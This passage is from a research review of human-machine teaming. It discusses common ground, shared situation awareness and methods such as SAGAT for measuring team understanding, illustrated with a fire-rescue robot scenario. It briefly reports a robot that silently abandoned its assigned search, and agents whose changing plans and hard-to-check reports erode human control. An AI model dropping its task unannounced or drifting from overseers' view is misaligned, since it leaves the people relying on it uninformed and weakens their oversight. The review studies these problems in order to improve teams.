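The operator and the leader lacked what psychologists who study conversation call "common ground". Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. Two pianists playing a duet need it to play the same piece and start together. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended the idea from conversation to teamwork, including teamwork with machines.

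They open with an example of two anaesthetists at a brain operation. The patient's heart rate had dropped while the senior doctor was out of the room, and the junior's treatment raised it too far. When the senior came back and remarked on the fast heartbeat, the junior needed only a few words to convey that it had been too slow before and that too fast was the better problem to have. Anyone without their training would have missed the point, and a doctor who had not seen the monitors might have too.

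In this account, common ground has three sources: what people bring with them, such as drills, habits and knowledge of one another; what happens while they work together; and what they can all see at the moment. At the fire, the crew share their training and a floor plan. The leader's radio call about going up the rear stairs should have added to their common ground, but the operator never heard it. The operator, working at a screen, can also see almost nothing that the people in the smoke can see.

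Team members do not have to know everything about each other. Klein and colleagues list five things that matter most:

- each member's role
- the routines the team can carry out
- each member's skills
- each member's goals, including how committed they are to the joint effort
- each member's "stance", such as how tired or rushed they are and what else is competing for their attention

A robot can report a version of the last item, such as a low battery or a clouding camera. It is much less likely to detect that the leader is exhausted.

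All of this rests on a usually unspoken agreement that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. People who work together agree to stay reasonably predictable, acknowledge messages, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and tell the others before they drop out. In the chapter's example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice's car. If a third person arranged this and Alice never confirmed it, Bob may see her take side streets, conclude that she is lost and turn off. Or Bob may take one wrong turn, and Alice may conclude that he knows the way and drive on. The agreement is hard to make through a go-between, which is the operator's role between the robot and the leader. By this standard, the robot in the original example was at fault for giving up its share of the search without telling the person who relied on it.

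### How common ground fails and how people repair it

Even good teams lose common ground, because each member keeps receiving different information and interpreting it differently. In the incidents Klein and colleagues studied, this happened when members had little experience of working together, had different data, did not know the reason for an order, or did not realise that a colleague was overloaded. Teams also lost common ground when communications failed or when members were confused about who knew what. Klein and colleagues discuss this confusion separately because it was so common.

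That confusion typically begins when one person wrongly assumes that another knows something. The other person doesn't realize they should know it, so they don't ask. The first person takes the silence as a sign that all is well and goes on interpreting everything the other does as if they had that knowledge.

A flight from Dallas to Miami shows how this works with three parties. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead, agreed a new route with the captain and the first air traffic control centre, and turned to about 30 other aircraft. The next centre rejected the new route and restored the old one. The captain accepted this, assuming that the controllers knew about the storms. But the controllers did not have the full weather picture, and the dispatcher did not know that the new route had been rejected. The aircraft circled behind the storms until it ran low on fuel, and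 the crew then flew through the weather to land. Each party had the information it thought its own decision required.

Klein and colleagues explain such failures with a "ladder" taken from the psychologist Herbert Clark. The person who receives a message has to notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Evidence from a higher rung covers the lower ones, since someone who acts sensibly on a message has presumably read it, but the reverse does not hold. Machines tend to produce evidence from the bottom of the ladder. A tick on the operator's screen may show that the leader's radio received the robot's warning, but not that the leader understood that three rooms were still waiting.

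Klein and colleagues recommend having people repeat a message back in their own words, but doubt that this is enough. Klein once asked an assistant to send a colleague the presentation Klein had used at a conference. She sent the slides but left out the handouts for an exercise, because to her the slides were the presentation. If she had told Klein which file she sent, he might have asked about the handouts. But she would probably have named the file only if she had been unsure what to send, and then she would have asked. Klein would have done better to tell her the purpose, which was for the colleague to run the same session. Similarly, if an operator hears the commander say that every room downstairs must be searched before anyone goes up, the operator will probably not leave out rooms 7 to 9.

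The full procedure takes time, and a crew that confirmed every message this way would have little left for other work. It seems sensible to keep it for messages where a misunderstanding would be dangerous and hard to spot, such as a change in who is searching what.

The theory has weaknesses as a tool. The chapter supports it with incidents and analogies from relay races, traffic and football, which show that such breakdowns happen but not how often, or how much a given remedy helps. *Reconsidering Common Ground* tried to apply Clark's theory to a recorded fragment of abdominal surgery and had difficulty. The National Academies cite that work in noting that some researchers find common ground hard to use in practice and lacking in measures. They prefer the term shared situation awareness, which researchers know how to measure.

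### Where machines make it harder

Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, examined each part of common ground to see which are likely to fail between a trained operator and a software agent. In their example, the two monitor an airspace together. The agent would send a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one by sight, while the operator would send the friendly aircraft on patrol.

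The disagreement could have many causes. The operator may not have noticed the unknown aircraft. Or the operator may know that another unit is about to shoot it down, in which case the agent could wrongly infer from the patrol order that the aircraft is harmless. Crews may also have been told to ignore aircraft that are not heading towards friendly forces, while the agent still follows the old tactics. Neither partner can identify the cause from the two conflicting orders alone.

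Wray and colleagues judge two gaps between people and agents to be the most serious. The two often start with different procedures and unwritten norms, because tactics change and nobody updates the agent. They also perceive the same scene differently, including what they attend to and remember. This ranking is informed opinion, based on the authors' experience building military systems, talks with other specialists and procurement documents. They propose an agent that keeps separate models of what it believes, what its teammate probably believes, and what it thinks they share. This resembles the model of the listener that planners use to choose explanations, but the agent also tracks what both sides know they have in common.

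### Identical and compatible knowledge

To reduce the meaning lost as information passes from person to person, a team can aim for team awareness in Endsley's sense, where each member knows what they need to know for their own job. The National Academies conclude from this that it is no use for one team member to have a piece of information if the person who needs it does not. Team awareness is a better target than showing everyone the robot's screen. The leader has no attention to spare for the screen, and headquarters, with several fires to follow, would have to work out which details mattered.

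People in different roles also need to draw different conclusions from the same fact. The committee gives the example of weather. An air operations officer has to work out what it means for flight patterns and delays, while an army officer has to work out what it means for the position of troops and supply vehicles. The committee recommends displays tailored to each role, with a window that people can open to see a colleague's view of the situation and then close. At the fire, the leader would normally see only the rooms still to search, and could call up the robot's view before deciding whether to follow it.

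Team members' goals can also differ and still fit together. Ryan Quandt's review of the National Academies report gives the example of soldiers who have to secure a position after pilots destroy a target there. If the enemy has abandoned the target, both jobs change, so both groups need to know that, even though they share little other information. Klein and colleagues add that differing viewpoints can improve a team's work, because members have to reconcile them. A leader who doubts the robot's reading of a heat source is more useful to the commander than one who simply accepts it.

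Shared understanding is hardest to build in teams put together for a single mission. According to the National Academies, members of these teams may work different shifts, use different terms, hold different security clearances and know little about what the others can do. Someone who needs to know why a machine acted may not have the clearance to see the reason.

*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) reports the psychologist Nancy Cooke's view that a good team depends more on effective interaction than on a large stock of shared knowledge. In this view, members mainly need to know when to volunteer information and when to ask for it. This differs less in practice from an emphasis on shared knowledge than it seems to, since knowing when to volunteer something requires an idea of what the other person is doing. But a brigade that followed Cooke would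 spend money on joint exercises before a shared display.

### What a Marine fireteam passes upwards

Fout and Ploski worked out what this might look like in an infantry unit. The US Marine Corps had been studying how a robot could join a fireteam, its smallest unit, and earlier theses had covered communication among members standing close together. Fout and Ploski examined what information the team and its robot had to exchange with commanders who might be far away.

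Their answer covers three things: the mission and the commander's intent; the positions, strength and activity of friendly and enemy forces; and the terrain and weather. A robot may not understand a new statement of intent, but it should at least recognise that the intent has changed and alert the Marines beside it. People and robots may also interpret their surroundings differently. A robot may report an obstacle where Marines would immediately recognise long grass.

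Each level of command gets less detail than the one below. The fireteam automatically sees where each of its members is, the squad leader sees whole fireteams, and so on up. A fireteam could still access news of events it is too far away to influence, but this news would not set off an alert. Important alerts should arrive in two forms, such as a vibration and a tone, and vary with their urgency.

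The analysis is careful, but Fout and Ploski tested none of it in a trial, and the filter most needs testing. It removes detail by design, so it could remove a qualifier such as "possible". It also has to account for who can influence what. The leader on the ground floor might get no alerts about the upper floor, and then climb the stairs without having looked up what had happened there. Fout and Ploski recognise part of this problem, and want designers to make any intelligent software that does the filtering as observable, predictable and directable as the robot.

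A military unit has another reason to limit its transmissions, since the enemy can detect them. Marine planners also expect to fight with damaged or jammed networks. In these conditions, a team can keep its common ground only if its members agreed beforehand on what silence would mean.

### Rescuers who took the controls back

Poor transparency between a robot and its operator can spread to the rest of the team. *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams* (Kruijff, 2012) describes a European project that took rescue robots to fire service training grounds in Germany and Italy.

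In one set of exercises in 2011, mixed teams of rescuers and scientists explored buildings with a ground robot and a small drone, both under remote control. The researchers recorded more than 12 hours of radio traffic. Commanders mostly described the situation so that everyone had the same picture of it, while the ground robot's operator announced where it was going next. In the most effective teams, the commander took the lead on the radio. The safety directors standing beside the robots had the best view, but the rules of the exercise forbade them to describe what they saw. This kept information from the decision-makers at the control post, who often fell back on their own judgement.

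That December, seven people took turns operating a ground robot in a mock tunnel accident near Rome, with smoke and poor light. The robot could drive itself to a chosen point and report what it had observed. But when the operators were unsure what it was doing, they stopped using this autonomy and went back to giving small movement commands or steering it directly, regardless of what it could do alone. Kruijff had heard of similar experiences with the robots at Fukushima. He concludes that people will not accept a robot's autonomy unless they can tell whether it is doing something, what it is doing and why, and whether it has registered the action as successful.

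These are early observations of seven people. Technical failures also caused some of the frustration, so taking over may often have been the right decision. But Casper and Murphy's work supports the same conclusion. According to Fout and Ploski, the lack of information about the robot's own state wasted 54 per cent of working time. This would also affect the rest of the team, because an operator who is steering through smoke has less attention for the radio. The leader and the commander would then hear less just when the robot is hardest to understand.

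Kruijff proposes writing reporting duties into every role, including the robot's. The robot's role would specify whom it tells about its actions and reasons, whose orders it accepts, and who has to know when it fails. In the fire example, the warning about the corridor would then have gone to the leader as well as the operator.

### Several people and an artificial teammate

Most experiments pair one person with one agent, so they cannot show how understanding spreads through a team. A 2018 study by Nathan McNeese and colleagues instead used teams of three, which flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. Two people served as navigator and photographer. The pilot was software in ten teams, a novice in ten, and an experienced member of the research staff in ten. The teams with the software pilot did as well overall as those with a novice, but handled each target less efficiently. The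 teams with the expert did best.

A related analysis by Mustafa Demir and colleagues suggests why. Teams with the software pilot volunteered less information than all-human teams and asked for less. Teams that volunteered more had better awareness and performed better. This supports Cooke's emphasis on interaction, although it is a correlation, and the software of the time understood only a narrow kind of English. A current language model would remove that limit, but understanding English would not be enough to predict when the photographer is about to need the next altitude.

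*Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) compared four kinds of team in a simulated emergency response: all human, two people and an AI, one person and two AIs, and all AI. The all-AI teams scored highest and the all-human teams lowest. People in the all-human teams felt they understood one another far better than people in the mixed teams did, but this feeling did not predict how well a team performed. The task evidently suited software, so the ranking may not carry over to a real emergency. The gap between feeling and performance is the more useful result, because a commander who asks crew members whether they understand one another will learn only whether they feel they do.

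### Following a swarm

Nobody can follow dozens of machines individually. Someone supervising a swarm, a large group of robots that coordinate among themselves, instead has to understand where the group is heading, how far it has spread and whether its members have settled on a choice. Fout and Ploski cite research by de Visser and Parasuraman that found an operator's workload depends less on the number of vehicles than on the kind of task each one is carrying out.

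In a study published in 2021, Karina Roundtree and colleagues tested two displays for operators supervising four simulated groups of 200 robots that had to choose the best of several sites. One display showed every robot, and the other showed only the state of each group. Operators performed better with the group display, and differences in their individual abilities mattered less.

Knowing the state of the group also helps people judge when to leave it alone. A swarm needs time to settle after a command, and Phillip Walker and colleagues showed in 2012 that an operator can do better by waiting before giving the next one, an effect they called "neglect benevolence". An operator who mistakes a settling swarm for one in trouble may keep interrupting it. Field exercises run by DARPA suggest that one person can manage many machines this way. In 2021, Julie Adams and colleagues estimated the workload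 of a commander in charge of more than 100 ground and air robots. The workload often rose above their overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.

However, a summary of the group can hide the one machine that matters. Headquarters may want to know only that ninety per cent of the building has been searched, but the firefighter outside room 8 has to know about room 8. A rescue team with a swarm would therefore need views of both the group and the individual machines, and a way to switch between them, for much the same reason that a Marine squad leader and a fireteam leader need different maps.

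### Lawless and the mathematics of interdependence

William Lawless, who treated the car and its operator in the Uber crash as a team, thinks that lists of who needs what are not enough. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers must master interdependence mathematically before human-machine teams can run efficiently and machines can explain their actions to teammates and to society.

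The central idea is that members of a good team give up some of their freedom to act separately. A small example shows part of this. If the robot and the leader each choose one of two floors independently, there are four possible arrangements, and identifying the actual one takes two yes-or-no answers (two bits of information). If they always take different floors, only two arrangements remain, and one answer gives both positions. An outsider who sees only the result cannot tell whether the leader chose and the robot followed or the other way round.

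Lawless and colleagues describe this using entropy, a measure of disorder or uncertainty. On their account, the structure of the best teams produces very little entropy, which leaves more energy for the team's work but makes each member's contribution hard to identify from outside. Failing teams give off information freely, as a divorcing couple does. They also insist that interdependence is more than the information that can be measured in bits, so the two-floor example captures only the simplest part of the theory.

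The 2019 article offers little evidence for its mathematical theory. A review for the US National Academy of Sciences found that the best scientific teams are highly interdependent, which shows that interdependence matters but not that this mathematics describes it. Otherwise the article argues mainly from cases that one can fit to a theory after the event, such as a merger fight between CBS and Viacom, film sequels that flopped and patients with surgically divided brains. It also relies on a preliminary report to treat the Uber crash as a case where the machine worked and the human failed, but the final investigation contradicts this. The article's point that the car should have shared what it had detected still holds, but it doesn't depend on the mathematics.

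The theory predicts that what people report about a team will correlate poorly with what the team does. *Who/What is My Teammate?* found such a poor correlation, which gives the prediction some support. But the simpler explanation that people find other people easier to relate to than software would account for this result equally well.

Quandt argues more carefully for a formal model. Good individual performances do not add up to a good team performance, so a theory of teams needs terms for the team's structure as well as its members. This seems right, but useful explanations don't require such a theory. Designers can already use interdependence tables to identify which warning the leader needs, and RescueBot's reasons improved people's awareness without any calculation of entropy. A formal model would be more valuable where nobody has drawn up a table in advance and the machine must work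 out who depends on it. Lawless (2025) continues the programme in *Interdependent Human-Machine Teams* and reviews what he sees as the limits of classical team science.

*Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) uses a different theory to reach a bleaker conclusion, that autonomous systems cannot form shared awareness with people at all. It argues that the machines lack a wide enough range of responses, cannot reason about what would have happened under different circumstances, and have no equivalent of the pain and pleasure through which a living thing senses how it is doing. The second point is much weaker now that language models routinely answer what-if questions. The third may be true but matter little to a fire crew. If the robot and the leader have matching records of who is searching which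 room, and both update them when the assignments change, they can coordinate whether or not the robot is aware of anything.

### Commanders and agents that change their plans

Armies already use briefings to check understanding between levels of command. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe two kinds. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and say how they understand their own tasks. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out those tasks, including routes, timings and risks. Both go beyond reading a message back, because a commander can spot misunderstandings in a plan that would go unnoticed in a repeated sentence. Madison and colleagues attribute part of the confusion at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, where an American attack aircraft fired on US Marines, to the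 lack of face-to-face briefings.

The paper predicts that AI will quickly produce many possible plans and let smaller staffs run larger operations. It proposes new displays to keep the different levels working towards the same end. Its prototype, OpsVision, has one mode for individual work and another for staff to work together from a common picture. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial. It also doesn't resolve the tension between fast replanning and briefings, which take as long as people need to talk and think. Staff who can replan in seconds will be tempted to skip them. An agent could give its own back brief, but a fluent restatement of the commander's intent is weak evidence that the agent's plan follows from that intent.

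The plan may also change after the briefing. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines language-model agents that revise their own steps as they work. According to the paper, such an agent may change its course of action during a job, and it may produce reports whose basis is hard to check. The agent itself may also change between jobs, through a software update, a new tool or what it has stored in memory.

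Theories of team awareness assume that people who keep sharing information will reach a shared understanding. Lou and colleagues argue that this may not happen with such an agent, because each update can be accurate when the agent sends it yet move people's expectations further from what the agent does next. They also argue that a person can agree with the agent at every step while losing control of the overall direction. They offer no experimental evidence and consider only one person working with one agent.

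The danger they describe would arise sooner in a larger team. At the fire, the operator might see the robot drop the heat source and turn towards the cellar, while the leader is acting on the plan from two minutes ago and headquarters on the one before that. All three would have understood the robot correctly at some point. Including a plan number in every message would at least let them notice that they were talking about different plans. A software update is harder to notice, because it can make the crew's training outdated without changing anything they would see before the next fire.

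## Measuring whether a team understands

A fire brigade could test its crew before the next fire to find out whether an update to its robot had made their training outdated. Asking the crew whether they understand the robot would be quickest, but they may be wrong, so researchers prefer questions with answers they can check. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens et al., 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews and identified 38 tools for measuring situation awareness alone. Most had little evidence behind them. The best supported was the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988.

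### Stopping the simulation

In a SAGAT test, researchers stop a simulated task without warning and ask people what is going on. The procedure has five steps.

1. The researchers derive the questions from the task. They list each person's goals, the decisions those goals require, and what the person has to perceive, comprehend and project to make each decision. To decide whether to send somebody into the corridor, the fire commander has to know where the robot and the leader are, which rooms that leaves uncovered, and whether smoke will reach those rooms first.
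2. They run the simulation and freeze it at random times, so that nobody can prepare. Moens and colleagues recommend waiting at least three minutes before the first freeze, leaving three to six minutes between freezes, and having at least two or three in each run.
3. They hide the screens and ask about 10 to 15 questions, in no more than two minutes.
4. They score the answers against the true state of the simulation. The simulator's log gives the robot's position, while experts who can see everything supply the answers to questions about what the situation means.
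5. They analyse each question or each level separately. A single total could hide the fact that a crew knows where everyone is but not what that implies.

Questions about what a machine will do next need extra care when its behaviour is learned. A scripted robot has one correct next move, but a robot with learned behaviour may take the stairs in seven out of ten reruns from the same moment. The best possible answer is then "It will probably take the stairs", even if the robot stays in the corridor this time.

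Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, calculated how often SAGAT detected a difference that researchers had expected, for example between two displays. It did so in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Moens and colleagues report a figure of 85.5 per cent across all 152 studies. They also note that the evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by its inventor, although many different researchers ran the underlying studies. Another weakness is that the expected difference may not exist, so a good test that finds no benefit from a useless display would count as a failure.

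Critics also object that the freezes may change what people know. If the first set of questions asks which rooms nobody has searched, the crew will probably keep count from then on. Paleja and colleagues used the technique in their Minecraft experiment but called it highly intrusive. The 11 studies that checked whether freezes harmed performance or workload found no harm, but a crew could work just as well after a freeze while paying attention to different things.

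Another objection is that SAGAT tests memory. An operator who can read the robot's battery level at a glance has no reason to memorise it, and will get a question about it wrong once the screen is blank. The objection matters less for a team leader in smoke, who has no screen to consult.

### Questions about the machine

Ordinary SAGAT questions cover the whole situation. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) proposes a version that focuses on what each person needs to know about the machine's behaviour. The questions follow the paper's three levels of explanation: what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

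In their example, a rover searches another planet for water while an engineer monitors its health and a scientist monitors its research. Both need some of the same information, such as which scientific tasks the rover has planned, but the researchers otherwise ask them different questions. While the rover drives between two sites, the researchers freeze the simulation and ask the engineer how much charge the battery has, how much power the rover needs to reach the next site, and whether it can both get there and carry out its task.

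Suppose the battery is at 40 per cent, the drive uses 15 per cent and the task uses 30. The rover cannot do both, because together they need 45 per cent. An engineer who gets the first two answers right and the third wrong has either forgotten how much charge the task uses or not done the arithmetic. A designer could fix either problem by showing the expected charge at the end of the task, but would not have known to do this from a lower total score alone.

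The rover example is hypothetical, and Sanneman and Shah present the method as a proposal. A team would still need ordinary questions, because the operator who understood the robot did not know the corridor was empty.

### Asking while the work goes on

Researchers cannot pause a real fire, or many live exercises, to ask questions. With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they instead ask people one question at a time while they work, leaving their screens on. People can wait until they are ready to take each question. The researchers record how long the answer takes and whether it is right, on the theory that someone with good awareness either knows the answer or knows where to look.

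The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids penalising people for looking facts up on the screen instead of memorising them. However, people tend to accept a question when they have a quiet moment, so the test misses the moments when they are most likely to lose track. Answering is also extra work. Endsley found that 6 of 15 studies of SPAM reported worse performance or higher workload, and that SPAM detected expected differences only 64 per cent of the time. Researchers can make the questions less artificial by having someone in the exercise ask them. For example, a commander could radio "which rooms are left?", which is a normal question in the job.

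### Predicting, describing and catching mistakes

Researchers can also show people a situation and ask what the machine will do next, or what it would have done if one fact had been different. This tests predictability directly, but the cases have to be chosen well. If the fire robot stays on the same floor in nine decisions out of ten, someone who always predicts that it will stay scores 90 per cent without understanding the robot, so the tenth decision is the informative one. Even a correct prediction can rest on a wrong reason. Someone may correctly predict that the robot will take the stairs, but think it does so because it "likes" stairs, and then be surprised when it passes the next staircase.

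Asking people to describe how the machine works can expose such reasons. Researchers learned this way that players thought a simple game agent felt fear. But descriptions are hard to score because judges may disagree about how accurate each one is. Articulate people also have an advantage, since a firefighter may know from experience when to keep clear of the robot but be unable to state the rule it follows.

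Spotting the machine's errors is the test closest to a supervisor's job. As in the display experiments, the score has to count good decisions rejected as well as bad ones caught, or an operator who rejected everything would get the best score. Even then, the score does not show how the operator spotted the errors. A commander who knows about the boiler upstairs can reject the robot's detour without knowing anything about how the robot chooses its route.

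### Ratings and eye movements

Questionnaires are cheap, and people can fill them in after a real job. In the best known, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate their own awareness. Most studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between these ratings and people's answers to factual questions. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. They also depend on the outcome, because people who succeed tend to decide that they knew what was happening.

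Confidence is still worth measuring if researchers compare it with accuracy. With one tool, researchers ask people factual questions and how sure they are of each answer. In one study using this tool, people who rated their own awareness higher were more confident but less accurate. An operator who is 90 per cent sure but right 60 per cent of the time is more dangerous than one who is wrong just as often but knows it, because the second will probably ask for help.

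Satisfaction with an explanation is different from understanding. It can help show whether people will keep using a system, but users of the chess assistant mentioned earlier were satisfied with wrong explanations.

Eye tracking continuously records where operators look, without asking them questions. It can show that an operator never looked at the leader's position and so did not learn it by looking. Operators can also look at information without understanding it, as some of the Boeing 747 pilots did, and eye tracking cannot detect this. Of the 10 studies that compared gaze with SAGAT or a variant, 4 found a significant correlation with at least one measure of eye movement. Gaze also changes with workload, and trackers can be awkward for people who wear glasses.

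### What two people both know

All of these measures score one person at a time. Scoring a team requires combining the individual scores, and the method used can change the result completely.

Suppose the brigade runs the original fire as a drill. Once the robot and the leader have both gone upstairs, the instructor freezes the drill and asks the operator and the leader the same eight questions.

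| Question | Operator | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Which floor is the robot on? | Right | Wrong |
| Why did it leave the corridor? | Right | Wrong |
| Which floor does the commander want cleared first? | Right | Right |
| Which front rooms has the leader searched? | Right | Right |
| Where is the nearest exit? | Right | Right |
| How long will the leader's air last? | Right | Right |
| Which floor is the leader on? | Wrong | Right |
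| Why did the leader go up? | Wrong | Right |

The operator and the leader each answer six of the eight questions correctly, so each scores 75 per cent and so does the average. But both are right on only four questions, so their jointly held knowledge is 50 per cent. Together they cover all eight, or 100 per cent. Four is the smallest overlap possible when two people each get six out of eight. It is slightly below the 4.5 questions (0.75 × 0.75 × 8) expected if they had been right or wrong independently of each other.

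The perfect combined score doesn't show that the team understands the situation either. To realise that the corridor is empty, one person has to know that both the robot and the leader are upstairs. The operator knows this only about the robot, and the leader knows it only about themselves. If the instructor asks whether anyone is searching the corridor, both will say yes, because the operator thinks the leader is there and the leader thinks the robot is.

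They agree on that answer, but it is false, and a score based on agreement would still count it in the team's favour. The next table compares the pair in the drill with two other imaginary pairs. In each of those pairs, the two members miss the same questions and give the same wrong answers.

| Pair | Each person's score | Same answer | Both right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and leader | 75% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
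| Both wrong on the same two questions | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Both wrong on the same six questions | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The last pair agree perfectly but are wrong about most of the fire. All their beliefs might have come from one mistaken radio message, much as readers of the report on the Chinese ship all relied on one query. The middle pair share more true beliefs than the operator and leader, but neither member can correct the other's mistakes.

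Mansikka, Harris and Virtanen (2023), in *Accuracy and Similarity of Team Situation Awareness in Simulated Air Combat*, therefore measure how close the pilots' knowledge is to the truth separately from how similar it is. When accuracy is low, pilots can be wrong in the same way or in different ways. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, developed a way to correct shared awareness scores for error in a military rescue exercise, and warned that leaving out the correction could make a team look better than it is. They also found that people had better shared awareness the further they were from the team that acted as the organisation's hub, possibly because people at the hub had to deal with many different matters.

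Even a corrected score can include questions that the operator and leader don't both need to answer. For example, the leader may not need to know why the robot left the corridor. If the job requires both people to know only which floor each of them is covering and which floor the commander wants cleared first, only three of the eight questions matter for shared awareness. The operator and leader both get just one of those three right.

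Factual questions also don't measure what team members believe about each other. Berggren (2014) treats team awareness as including people's understanding of roles and their assumptions about what colleagues know. It finds no consensus on how to assess either. An instructor could ask the operator, "Does the leader know where the robot is?"

A freeze also provides little information about timing. *From "Knowing What" to "Knowing When"* proposes measuring how closely synchronized team members' awareness is. If the operator learns at 14:02 that the robot has left and the leader learns at 14:06, both will answer correctly in a freeze at 14:10. The freeze won't detect the four minutes when the leader was relying on a robot that had gone.

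### Reconstructing what pilots knew

Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, asked their questions after the mission, without freezing the simulation. They began with 298 things a flight of four fighters might need to know. Instructors shortened the list, 61 pilots rated the importance of each item left, and 11 experienced instructors and test pilots settled the final version.

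In the experiment, 39 combat-ready pilots flew simulated missions in groups of four. Afterwards, an instructor replayed each mission using cockpit video, flight paths and sensor records. At each critical moment, such as a choice of tactics, the instructor paused the replay and an interviewer asked the pilots what they had known at that point. The score measured how well that knowledge matched the replay.

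The method suits fire brigades, which already review exercises and could add the robot's log to the replay. Its weakness is that a pilot watching the replay may sincerely remember having known something they have only just learned from it. Collecting the answers before showing what happened would help.

In an older technique, researchers introduce a "roadblock", such as a failed communication system, and observe whether the team members notice and adapt together. For example, an instructor could block the leader's radio for two minutes and see who notices. This shows how awareness spreads, but not what the team knows when nothing goes wrong.

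### Feeling informed, being informed and doing well

Mansikka and colleagues found a strong relationship between the accuracy of a flight's awareness and both its own losses and the number of enemy aircraft it shot down. Each further gain in accuracy brought a smaller gain in performance. This makes sense at the fire too, where learning that the corridor is empty could save a life but the robot's exact battery level might change nothing.

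Other studies mostly find a weaker link. In a meta-analysis of 77 papers, Bakdash and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, which means awareness accounted statistically for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so better awareness could sometimes go with slightly worse performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate link. Endsley is more positive about how well SAGAT predicts performance, but Bakdash and others, as reported by Moens and colleagues, argue that selecting statistically significant results can exaggerate such links.

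Understanding and performance are only loosely linked, for several reasons. Becoming well informed takes time, and in an early study of emergency control teams, the time spent sometimes outweighed the benefit of the knowledge. People may also know exactly what is wrong but be unable to fix it. Luck can affect the result too. In the drill, the robot and the leader are both heading for the same casualty, and the operator feels informed but is misinformed. If the corridor rooms turn out to be empty, the crew may still finish with an excellent rescue time, and the operator will feel that the plan worked.

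An evaluation needs to measure both performance and awareness, preferably in the same people during the same session, along with their confidence. A brigade that measured only rescue times would conclude that nothing needed fixing. If it measured only awareness, it might buy a display that people learn from but that never changes what they do, which is roughly what happened with the robot's decision tree in the Minecraft experiments.

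### Students, pairs and ten-minute missions

Most experiments in this field used simulations, often with students. This doesn't necessarily weaken the measurement, since Endsley found that SAGAT detected differences equally well whatever the experience of the people tested. But the benefit of a display or explanation may not carry over to professionals. They already know much of the information it provides, so they may gain less from it, as the expert Minecraft players did. They may also gain more, because they know how to use a detail such as the age of a report. We can't tell from student results which is more likely.

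Simulated work can also differ from real work in ways that affect everyone. People in a simulated fire are not frightened and do not have to answer for a death. Moens and colleagues cite evidence that drivers react faster on real roads than in simulators.

The experiments in Verhagen's dissertation paired one person with one agent, which Verhagen lists as a limitation. A pair has only one relationship in which understanding can fail, while a team of five has ten. Unlike a pair, a larger team can also have a go-between who drops the word "possible" from a message, or a third member who notices that two others have misunderstood each other.

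Scripted agents behave the same way for every participant, and the researchers know the right answers. But the agents' mistakes are planned, usually with a clue that an attentive person could find. A robot that runs on a language model may fail in ways nobody anticipated, and differently for each participant. Researchers then need more participants and a recording of each run to score answers against.

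Short sessions probably distort the results in two ways. In a ten-minute mission, people have little time to learn how the robot behaves, so explanations may look more useful than they would after a month. People also have little time to grow bored or complacent, so the experiment may overstate how carefully they read those explanations. Researchers would have to test the same crew repeatedly over weeks to separate the two effects.

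The existing experiments are also hard to combine, because nearly every group builds its own task and writes its own questions. Verhagen proposes a shared set of categories and guidelines, reusable patterns for designing teams, modular testbeds, and templates for describing studies. With a modular testbed, one group could change the robot's explanations while keeping the building, the victims and the questions the same. Another group could then repeat the test with firefighters instead of students. A template would require researchers to state exactly what each display showed, which would have prevented the conflicting accounts of the second IMPACT experiment.

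As an easier step, Moens and colleagues suggest that researchers always publish their SAGAT questions. Readers could then check whether a display improved people's understanding or merely showed them the answers. But shared materials carry a risk, because a flaw in a popular testbed would affect every study that used it. A few different testbeds, including at least one for larger teams, would be safer than a single standard one.

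Military researchers have long had trouble agreeing on how to measure situation awareness. After friendly fire killed British troops and the Tornado crew in 2003, *Situation awareness measurement*, by Salmon and colleagues, reviewed the available techniques for use in command systems and concluded that none was yet both valid and reliable. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) still found no single standard for operational tests.

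### An experiment that kept every message

When a team communicates in writing, researchers can study its understanding from the record of its ordinary work. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, did this for a team of one scientist and a group of AI agents at a US laboratory. The team used an intense X-ray beam to map how tiny rods arrange themselves in a thin film. One agent led the others, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and wrote reports. The scientist set the goals and could question any agent.

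Three sessions, with more than 50 active hours in total, produced 4,794 messages. An auditing program built on a language model first labelled the purpose of each message without seeing who had sent it. It then extracted the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. For corrections, it traced who introduced the error, who caught it and who fixed it. It linked decisions to the ideas and evidence behind them, to changes in the agents' code and to later results. A link counted only if at least two of three checks by the model supported it.

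About half of all decisions drew on another participant's idea or evidence, and 59 to 68 per cent of corrections involved more than one participant. The scientist wrote less than 1 per cent of the text but made about a third of the decisions.

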